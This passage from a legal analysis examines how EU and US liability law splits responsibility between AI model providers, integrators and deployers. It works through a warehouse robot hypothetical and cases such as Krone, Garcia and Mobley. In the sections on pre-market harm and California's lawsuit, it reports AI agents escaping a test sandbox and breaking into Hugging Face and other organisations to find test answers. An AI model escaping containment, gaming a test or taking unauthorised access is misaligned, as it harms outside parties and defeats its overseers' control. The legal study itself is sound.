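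If the court awards €200,000, the robot maker pays and then tries to recover part of the cost from others. It might recover something from the logistics firm, though some countries protect employers against such claims. Recovering from the model provider is harder, because the robot maker normally can't rely on the presumptions that helped the worker, and their contract may cap the amount. Most likely, the worker gets the full sum and the robot maker or its insurer bears most of it, even if the model provider made the worse mistake.

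### Changing one fact at a time

**The robot damages only stock.** Nobody is near the racks, but the falling crates destroy €50,000 worth of the logistics firm's goods. The firm cannot claim under the directive because it is a company. A self-employed trader who owned the goods could not claim either, since the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family whose stored furniture was in the crates could claim. The logistics firm has to rely on its purchase contract with the robot maker, and that contract may limit the maker's liability. It has no contract with the model provider and would have to prove that the provider was careless.

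**The model provider updates the model overnight without notice.** The stack falls at nine the next morning. The worker's claim is the same as before. The robot maker authorised updates in its contract, so it cannot object that it had no time to test this one. Its position would be much stronger in a claim based on carelessness, since few courts would blame it for failing to test a version it did not know about. None of the safety rules required the model provider to give notice. This is an information gap, and a single statute would leave it open too unless it included a duty to give notice.

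**The robot maker goes bankrupt.** The worker can demand the whole €200,000 from the model provider, but must now prove that the model itself was defective. The court can order the provider to disclose its test results, but the robot's design file belongs to a company that may no longer function. Without that file, the provider could also struggle to show that the robot's design was at fault. The dealer who sold the robot is not liable in the manufacturer's place, because distributors are liable only when the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, and this robot's manufacturer is known. Member States may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, and the directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the claim against the model provider fails, the worker faces a compensation gap. Merging the laws would not close it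 unless lawmakers also added compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

If the robot maker ignores the model's stated purpose and the provider's terms, which forbid use in robots, the worker's claim against the robot maker does not change. The ban alone does not protect the model provider either. If the court finds the model defective, the provider owes the worker the full amount, even though the robot maker broke the terms. If the provider proves that the defect came from the robot's design, including the choice of an unsuitable model, it owes nothing. When one company seeks recourse from the other, the breach can shift part of the compensation between them.

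### The remaining gaps

In May 2026 the EU closed one small gap by correcting the directive's start date from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules cover a robot first sold on 9 December. The larger gaps come from the substance of the laws.

| Harm | Kind of gap | Would it remain in a single law that made the same choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to business property | Compensation gap | Yes |
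| Purely financial loss caused by an ordinary AI agent | Scope gap | Yes |
| Discrimination without physical damage | Compensation gap, with a hand-over gap on proof | Partly |
| Harmful advice that a person reads and follows | Scope gap, if courts treat the advice as information | Yes |
| Medical use of a model not sold for medicine | Scope gap | Yes |
| Harm before a model reaches the market | Scope gap | Yes |

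These classifications concern the AI Act, product safety law and the Product Liability Directive. National contract and negligence law also applies, and sometimes allows a claim when those three do not.

### Lost money and damaged business property

An AI agent can lose a lot of money without damaging anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. If an agent did this to a small shop in Europe, the shop would have no claim under the directive.

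The AI Act would not help much either. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk, and the Act's accuracy requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that assesses people's credit has to meet them from December 2027, while one that buys stock for a shop does not. Ordinary agents therefore fall outside the scope of these requirements. For damaged stock, only compensation is missing, because the machinery rules do require robots to be safe for property.

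Lawmakers had reasons to exclude these losses. Businesses can insure their goods and negotiate over risk, and one faulty update to a widely used model could cost thousands of companies money on the same day. Without a cap on that liability, a developer might be unable to insure against it. The argument is much weaker for consumers, who cannot negotiate. In October 2026, according to ActuIA, the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the losses themselves. EU consumer law can entitle the buyer of a faulty digital service to a repair or a refund, but leaves damages for the lost money to national law.

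### Discrimination and other violations of rights

Suppose an employer uses a CV-sorting tool, built on a general-purpose model, that gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names. From December 2027, newly supplied tools of this kind will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including checking data for bias. An authority can fine the tool's maker for a breach, but the Act gives rejected applicants no compensation. The directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity, so it helps them only if the rejection causes a medically recognised psychological injury.

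Applicants can sue the employer under anti-discrimination law. If they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. But each applicant sees only one rejection, and the pattern appears only in the scores of hundreds of people. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (C-415/10) that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, but that a court may count the employer's complete refusal to provide information as evidence against it. These claims are also mainly against employers, so the company that built the tool and the company that trained the model may owe the applicants nothing, even if one of them caused the bias.

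Data protection law can fill part of the gap, because it provides compensation for distress and other non-material damage if a company breaks its rules. It helps less when a company processed the data lawfully but the result was still discriminatory. Public bodies that protect equal treatment can obtain the documents required by the AI Act. Under the July 2026 amendment, they request these documents from the authority that supervises the system, but they can still ask the company directly where other laws give them that power.

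Authorities may not notice a problem spread across many small employers. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include some violations of fundamental rights. According to *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance counts only violations that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale, such as discriminatory recruitment. Suppose fifty small firms build separate tools on the same biased model, and each tool affects a few dozen applicants. If authorities measure scale tool by tool, nobody may have to report anything, even though thousands of people have lost a fair chance of a job.

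The single-law test gives a mixed result here. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. It would have let claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused the system's output. When the Commission withdrew it, claimants were left without the help with proof that the AI Act had left to another law, which is a hand-over gap. But the directive would only have made existing national claims easier to prove. It would not have created a new right to compensation for discrimination, so the split between laws does not explain why the applicants have no direct claim against the companies further up the chain.

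### Harmful advice and the *Krone* ruling

An Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, printed a tip for treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. It told readers to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher for €4,400, arguing that the newspaper was a defective product.

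In *Krone* (C-65/20), decided in June 2021, the Court of Justice ruled against the injured reader. The newspaper was a physical product, but the advice was a service unrelated to how the paper was made, presented or used, so the advice did not make the paper defective. The Court added that she might still have a claim on other grounds, such as fault.

The Court was interpreting the 1985 directive. Its replacement covers software but not information, and a chatbot's answer could count either as the behaviour of a defective product or as information, like the newspaper's tip. Suppose a model that controls a heat pad makes the newspaper's mistake and keeps the pad on for three hours instead of three minutes. The new directive clearly covers the burn. If a chatbot makes the same mistake in telling a user how long to keep an ordinary heat pad on, and the user follows the advice and suffers the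 same burn, the chatbot's maker could use the publisher's argument from *Krone*.

There is a good argument for treating the chatbot differently from the newspaper, because the chatbot's software generated the wrong number of hours, while the publisher's printing press had no influence on the number. If the software often confuses minutes with hours, that is a flaw in how it works, and the public buys it largely for its answers. The argument against is that this would make a supplier liable without fault for every false sentence that leads to an injury, while doctors and newspapers are usually liable only for carelessness. A court could compromise by finding a defect only if the claimant shows a repeated or unusually dangerous failure.

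Until the Court of Justice decides such a case, harmful advice probably falls into a scope gap. The gap results from the definition of a product in one law, so merging that law with the AI Act would not close it.

### Medical use without a medical purpose

EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Courts determine the purpose mainly from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the Court of Justice held that equipment for measuring human brain activity was not a medical device if its manufacturer had not intended it for medical use. A company that offers a chatbot for general use can therefore usually stay outside the medical device rules, even if it knows that many people describe their symptoms to the chatbot.

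In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would follow an instruction to keep their answers outside the medical device category. They gave the models the criteria that the US Food and Drug Administration uses to decide whether software that supports clinical decisions is a device. They then described cases from five fields, including cardiology and psychiatry, and asked for advice first on preventive care and then in an emergency.

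All the final answers on preventive care stayed within the limits. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. The researchers judged the advice clinically appropriate, but some of it, such as putting in an intravenous line, was suitable only for a trained clinician. Both models also often gave this kind of advice to a user posing as a desperate junior doctor.

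This study was small, used American criteria, and tested models that companies have since replaced. It did not measure whether anyone would be harmed, but it suggests that a supplier's statement of purpose, and even a direct instruction to the model, may not determine what a model does in an emergency.

The supplier's stated purpose affects both whether a chatbot is a medical device and whether it is high-risk, because the AI Act uses the medical device rules to decide which medical AI is high-risk. A chatbot that is not a medical device is therefore not high-risk on that ground. If a hospital starts using the chatbot to rank emergency patients, the hospital changes its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. A patient who uses it at home does not take on those duties, because the Act does not treat private users as deployers. Nobody has the high-risk duties for that use. A single law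 that relied on the supplier's stated purpose would leave the same gap.

The gap may be justified. If every model able to answer a medical question counted as a medical device, almost every general-purpose chatbot would need approval, and people without easy access to a doctor might lose a useful source of help. This argument is weakest when a company studies how often people use its chatbot for medical questions, trains the model to answer them better, and still calls it a general assistant.

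### Harm before a model reaches the market

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the test, which measured how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

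The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places the model on the market. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then, as noted in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The lawyer Barry Scannell relied on this exemption when he told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which also relays his comments, an unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

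The Commission's position makes sense as policy, but the text of the Act does not clearly support it. The Act's rules on models depend on whether a company has supplied a model, and an escape does not count as supplying one. The position also has a practical weakness, because the most useful duty would be to secure the test environment, and that duty has to apply before the escape.

OpenAI had stronger obligations for any model involved that was already on the market. If that model carried systemic risk, Article 55 applied, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026). But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never placed on the market. OpenAI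 could argue that its duties for the released model did not cover what the internal model did.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The argument that it had to report would be much weaker if the incident had involved only unreleased models.

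It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A break-in that copies files might cause none of these. The voluntary Code of Practice deals with break-ins more directly, giving signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Even so, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and notes that the Act's threshold is not entirely clear.

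The AI Office has started to test the extent of its powers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office's questions cover security, including whether companies test models in environments that the models cannot escape. The Office has not found that either company broke the law.

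#### Why product liability probably does not apply

Hugging Face has several obstacles to a claim under the Product Liability Directive, and any of the first three would be enough to defeat it:

- Hugging Face is a company, and only natural persons can claim.
- Its servers and code are business property.
- A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.
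- The new directive does not cover products supplied before 9 December 2026, so the 1985 rules would apply to a model already on sale in July.

An individual who used Hugging Face for a hobby would not have the first problem. But the new directive covers private data only if someone destroys or corrupts them, so it would not compensate a user whose files an agent merely copied.

The directive covers some products that nobody sells. A product is *put into service* when somebody first uses it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity without having placed it on the market. A company that ran its own European warehouse with an unreleased model could therefore be liable to an injured visitor. A laboratory that only tests the model, particularly outside the EU, has a better argument that it has not put the model into service.

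The AI Act and the directive both apply only once a model is supplied or first used commercially, so neither can serve as a backup when harm occurs earlier. In Landau's terms, the two laws do not fail independently. Merging them would not close the gap unless lawmakers also made some duties begin during development.

### Can national fault law fill the gaps?

The directive leaves other national claims intact, including negligence claims, which can reach much further. Companies can bring them, the model does not have to be on the market, and any of the three parties in the chain can be sued. Some countries also allow claims for purely financial loss. France's Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, while Germany's general negligence rule protects health, property and similar rights but usually does not cover purely financial loss.

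Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence for a claim of this kind. OpenAI found in its own technical report that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). 虎嗅网 noted in September that Hugging Face had not publicly pursued OpenAI and was working with it to repair the damage. However, California has since sued OpenAI under state law (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

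Most claimants will not have a published investigation to rely on. The logistics firm with €50,000 of broken stock would have to prove that the model provider should have tested the new version more carefully, that better testing would have revealed the problem, and that the problem caused the accident. It cannot use the directive's rules on disclosure of evidence or its presumptions of defect. National courts have their own rules for obtaining evidence, and some give claimants more access than others.

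A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the firm might not sue. If it has a 70% chance of proving each of the three points, and the chances are independent, it has about a 34% chance of proving all three (0.7³). The claim is then worth about €17,000 on average. If technical experts cost €20,000, suing makes no financial sense, even before counting the other side's legal costs, which the firm may have to pay if it loses. The same problem applies to any moderate loss that is expensive to explain.

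The standard of care is also uncertain, because few judgments establish how much testing a careful provider should do before it replaces a model that thousands of products use. A breach of the AI Act may count as evidence of fault, although courts will differ on whether duties such as documentation exist to protect the claimant. If the provider is outside Europe, the claimant may also have to enforce the judgment in the provider's home country.

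Some harms outside the scope of other regimes therefore go uncompensated under fault law, because the victim has a legal right but enforcing it may cost more than the claim is worth. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament now argue that the testing incidents show gaps in the legislation, and it also reports renewed calls for EU rules on AI liability.

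### What do counts of AI laws find?

Some researchers look for gaps by comparing many laws with a list of risks. The largest such project comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It uses CSET's AGORA collection of laws, standards and other documents about AI. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents. They later expanded the mapping to over 1,000.

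The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear and specific references to the risk, with at least several sentences of description. Security weaknesses, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency were among the risks covered by the most documents. The fewest documents covered AI welfare, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

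These results are a weak guide to European law because AGORA consists mostly of documents from the United States, the majority of them federal, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns. The paper also advises against relying on its finding that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, because the language model did not interpret that category well enough. Six documents are also a small sample for checking how a model will classify a thousand.

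The larger problem is that the project measures how much a document discusses a risk, and a document can discuss a risk at length while excluding most of the victims. The Product Liability Directive covers property damage in detail, so it could score well on that subject, but it does not compensate the logistics firm for its stock. The project can also miss protection that exists, because AGORA includes only documents that deal directly with AI. It omits general laws that may apply to AI anyway, such as a country's ordinary negligence rules.

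*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an online essay, uses a stricter scale. It scores 21 laws, policies and other instruments against 29 risks, from 0 if an instrument ignores a risk to 3 if it contains both measures against the risk and ways to enforce them. The average was 0.64, below the score for merely mentioning a risk. The essay found almost no coverage of economic and societal risks, and found that companies' voluntary policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models.

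This is one person's judgement, and the average is hard to interpret when different laws cover different risks. Suppose each of three laws scores 3 on a different third of the risks and 0 on the rest. Their average is only 1, although every risk has a law with enforceable rules. The highest score any law gets on each risk would be more useful for finding gaps.

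## How does United States law assign responsibility along the chain?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act or the Product Liability Directive. When a product built on a general-purpose model hurts someone, the victim normally sues under state tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for injuries. State statutes add some duties for AI companies, and federal agencies regulate particular sectors. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews AI in medical devices, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules.

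OSHA's rules mainly apply to employers. If the warehouse were in Texas, OSHA could fine the logistics firm for letting staff work too close to the robots, but the robot maker would not have to do anything like the EU's conformity assessment before selling the robots. Most of the pressure on the robot maker and the model provider would come from possible lawsuits.

### The rule for component suppliers

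The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. A Restatement becomes law in a state only when that state's courts adopt it. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997) deals with companies that supply components. Such a company is liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

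1. The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

Tennessee adopted the rule in a case that resembles the warehouse accident. *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (Drowota, 2001) describes a factory line that stamped metal parts for microwave ovens. Komatsu supplied the presses, each with a light curtain that stopped the line if anything broke the beam. Another company, Orii, designed the layout to the factory's specifications. The layout put a robot inside the light curtain of the last press, so the factory had to switch that curtain off. A worker reached between the disabled sensors to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press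 crushed his hand.

The worker settled with Orii and pursued Komatsu. The worker's expert conceded that his criticism was of the line, not of the press as a separate product. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the component rule was part of Tennessee law. The justices said it was, and noted that every court they had found that faced the question had adopted the rule.

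Courts defend the rule mainly on grounds of cost, because a supplier held responsible for every use of its part would need experts in each customer's business to check designs it had no role in. According to the Florida Bar, the rule also means that the supplier of a sound component generally has no duty to warn about dangers in the finished product. In a Texas case that reached the Fifth Circuit, victims' families blamed a generator for several deaths. The trial court applied the rule and held that Fuji, which had made the generator's engine, had no duty to the people who died.

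A model provider with thousands of customers has a good claim to this protection because it cannot review every robot and call-ranking tool. But the cost argument is weaker for a model than for an engine. Unlike an engine maker, which loses track of its engines after selling them, a company that runs its model on its own servers can see how the model performs and quickly change it for every customer.

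### Is the model defective in itself?

Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Claimants often struggle to show that a better design was feasible, but the warehouse worker can cite the previous version of the model, which planned safely around the same racks for eight months.

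The model provider would answer that the court must compare the overall safety of the two versions. Suppose the old version returned 40 dangerous plans per million, none of them involving stacks, while the new one returns 10, all of them involving stacks. The new version would be safer overall even though it caused this accident. The worker might reply that the provider could have tested the new version on stacked crates and corrected that weakness before release. A court would then have to decide how much testing makes sense for a model that does thousands of jobs.

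California's courts make this easier for claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This resembles the EU's presumptions of defect, though a claimant in California does not first have to show that proving the defect would be excessively difficult.

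### Did the model provider help build the product?

If the model is not defective, the worker must rely on the second branch of section 5. Under the official comments, substantial participation includes designing a component specifically for the product or playing a substantial role in choosing which component to use. Building to a customer's specifications or only giving technical advice does not count. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a page on California's standard jury instruction, quotes the same test from that state's Supreme Court. The table applies this test to the warehouse.

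| What the model provider did | Substantial participation? |
|---|---|
| Sold access on standard terms, with general instructions | No |
| Answered the robot maker's technical questions | Probably not |
| Retrained the model to plan for this particular robot | Probably |
| Helped redesign how the robot describes its racks to the model | Probably |
| Replaced the model eight months after the robots went on sale | Unclear |

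The last row, which describes the warehouse case, is the difficult one. The provider changed a working part of a finished robot, which looks like participation in the ordinary sense. But the provider did not know the robot existed, and the comments are about suppliers that help design the product. A court could more naturally ask whether the new version was itself defective.

This second branch has no direct equivalent in the EU directive, under which a component maker is liable only if its component is defective. An American model provider can owe compensation for a model that isn't defective if it helped fit the model badly into the robot. The rule also gives the provider a reason to avoid helping customers who need it, which is presumably why the comments exempt advice.

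### *Garcia* and the claim that Google supplied a component

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character A.I. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders. She also sued Google, where the founders had developed the language model LaMDA.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) on 21 May 2025, before considering any evidence. The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies' founders first built the underlying model at Google, which had refused to release LaMDA on safety grounds, and that Google later supplied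 the computing power that ran the app. In August 2024, Google licensed the technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider. The judge disagreed at this stage, relying on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided technical infrastructure essential to developing and running it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. On those allegations, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I." and could be liable as a component manufacturer.

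This can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, Google was exceptionally close to the app, and merely selling access to a model would not make a company liable. On the broad reading, providing essential infrastructure is enough, which would cover almost every company that runs a model for its customers. The narrow reading fits section 5 better, because a part can be essential to a product even when its supplier has no say in the product's design, as with Komatsu's presses in the microwave factory.

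The judge also let the product liability claims proceed, even though the app was software, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech protected by the Constitution. The distinction between design and ideas resembles the one a European court would need after *Krone*, the case about the newspaper's horseradish tip. Garcia complained about features such as chatbots that insisted they were real people, which are easier to call design choices than a wrong answer to a medical question would be.

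The ruling has limited authority. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the allegations against Google and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology confused the judge. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. It also reports that Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied designing any component of the app.

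*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 courts had also rejected a defence for chatbots based on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's answers come from the model provider's own software, but a broad reading of Section 230 would still have ended many claims before anyone examined the design.

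Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability with negligence and unfair competition. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have grouped many similar claims into one coordinated proceeding. These cases may establish whether a chatbot is a product under liability law. They will do less to settle what a model provider owes when someone else builds a product with its model, because OpenAI both trained the model and sold the chatbot.

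### *Mobley* and the vendor as the employer's agent

Discrimination law offers another way to bring a claim against a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday instead of the employers. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

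The federal laws on discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents. The judge reasoned that employers had given Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. If software vendors escaped liability for doing that job, employers could avoid the law by delegating it. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley could continue with a claim of *disparate impact*, meaning that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it.

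In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. Still, a collective action against the vendor can use results from many employers, which makes it easier to show the kind of pattern that a single European applicant cannot see.

*Mobley* would be harder to apply to a model provider. Suppose Workday had built its screening tool on another company's general-purpose model. The employers delegated the sorting of candidates to Workday, and most would not know whose model it used. A court might find that Workday had delegated the job in turn, but the model provider would answer that it only supplied a tool. Workday stayed in the case because the court distinguished between running a tool and doing the employer's job.

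### Why California sued over a nuisance

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about the security of its tests, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. Smalley reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its technical report and its stronger safeguards.

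The title page of the complaint cites two laws. One lets public bodies act against a *public nuisance*. In California, this means something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and affects a considerable number of people at once. The classic example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The alternatives to these two laws fit the incident less well.

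| Legal route | What the state would have to show | Fit with the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defective product that a company sold or distributed, and an injury | Poor, because the models mainly involved were unreleased |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused damage to the claimant | Poor for the state, because the main loss was Hugging Face's |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | A breach of specific duties on planning, disclosure or reporting | Partial, because the law concentrates on catastrophic risk |
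| Public nuisance | An unreasonable and substantial interference with something the public shares | Plausible but untested |
| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Good for the misleading statements, less certain for the testing itself |

When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, it pleaded strict liability and negligence as well as nuisance and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). ChatGPT was on the market and people had used it, but California's complaint is about what happened inside a laboratory, so doctrines that begin with a sale were of little use to California. The AI Act and the EU directive do not apply to unreleased models for the same reason, but California could fall back on older, vaguer laws.

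Bernard and Hendrix note that eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied mainly on claims that the company had overstated its products' safety, and that Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. State attorneys general routinely sue under consumer protection law, which lets them obtain penalties without proving any individual's loss, so its use here is weaker evidence of a gap in responsibility than it might seem.

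Both of California's theories have weaknesses. Courts disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond land and pollution. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it did not want nuisance to replace product liability. OpenAI can also argue that it has repaired its testing environment, so there is nothing left to stop. The state responds by citing other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these include agents entering the systems of dozens of other organisations.

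The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million customers who had read a misleading statement about testing, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The injunction may matter more than either figure, since a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, in effect setting a safety rule for one company after the accident.

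Private groups have started to use the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, seeks an injunction against five companies, including Anthropic and Google. Unlike the state, private claimants must have lost money or property themselves, and they cannot obtain damages. Hugging Face would have to bring its own negligence claim to recover the cost of repairing its systems, and courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

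### What state AI laws require

Few state AI statutes give injured people a claim. They mostly create duties that the state's attorney general enforces.

| Law | Developer or model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and documents for deployers | Risk management, impact assessments and notice to the people affected |
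| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Nothing |
| California's training-data law (2024) | A public summary of the data used to train generative AI | Nothing |
| California's AB 316 (2025) | No defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | The same |

Colorado's act came closest to the European approach. It divided duties between developers and deployers, and required developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers postponed it before it took effect. The act dealt with discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, so it would not have applied to a robot that topples crates.

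California's frontier law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and so would not have met that condition, although other parts of the law might apply. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. California might use such a failure in its case against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

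Under AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the system acted on its own. In the warehouse accident, neither the robot maker nor the model provider could blame the planner as if it were a third person. The law does not decide who pays, and each company could still argue that the other caused the accident or that nobody could have foreseen it.

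State lawmakers also struggle to distinguish a model from a product. Wang and colleagues point to a New Mexico bill that would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A bank could list the forty factors in a credit-scoring system, but nobody can produce such a list for a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses and their effects, and use technical measures such as computing power sparingly because such measures are poor proxies for harm.

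Companies are challenging some of these laws in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block the training-data law. The company argued that its datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they are not public, and that forcing their disclosure is unconstitutional. The EU asks model providers for a similar summary of training data, so a ruling for xAI would leave American integrators with less public information than European ones.

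### The AI LEAD Act and federal preemption

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring American law closer to the EU directive. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would be liable as a developer. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights, and it would let states adopt stricter rules.

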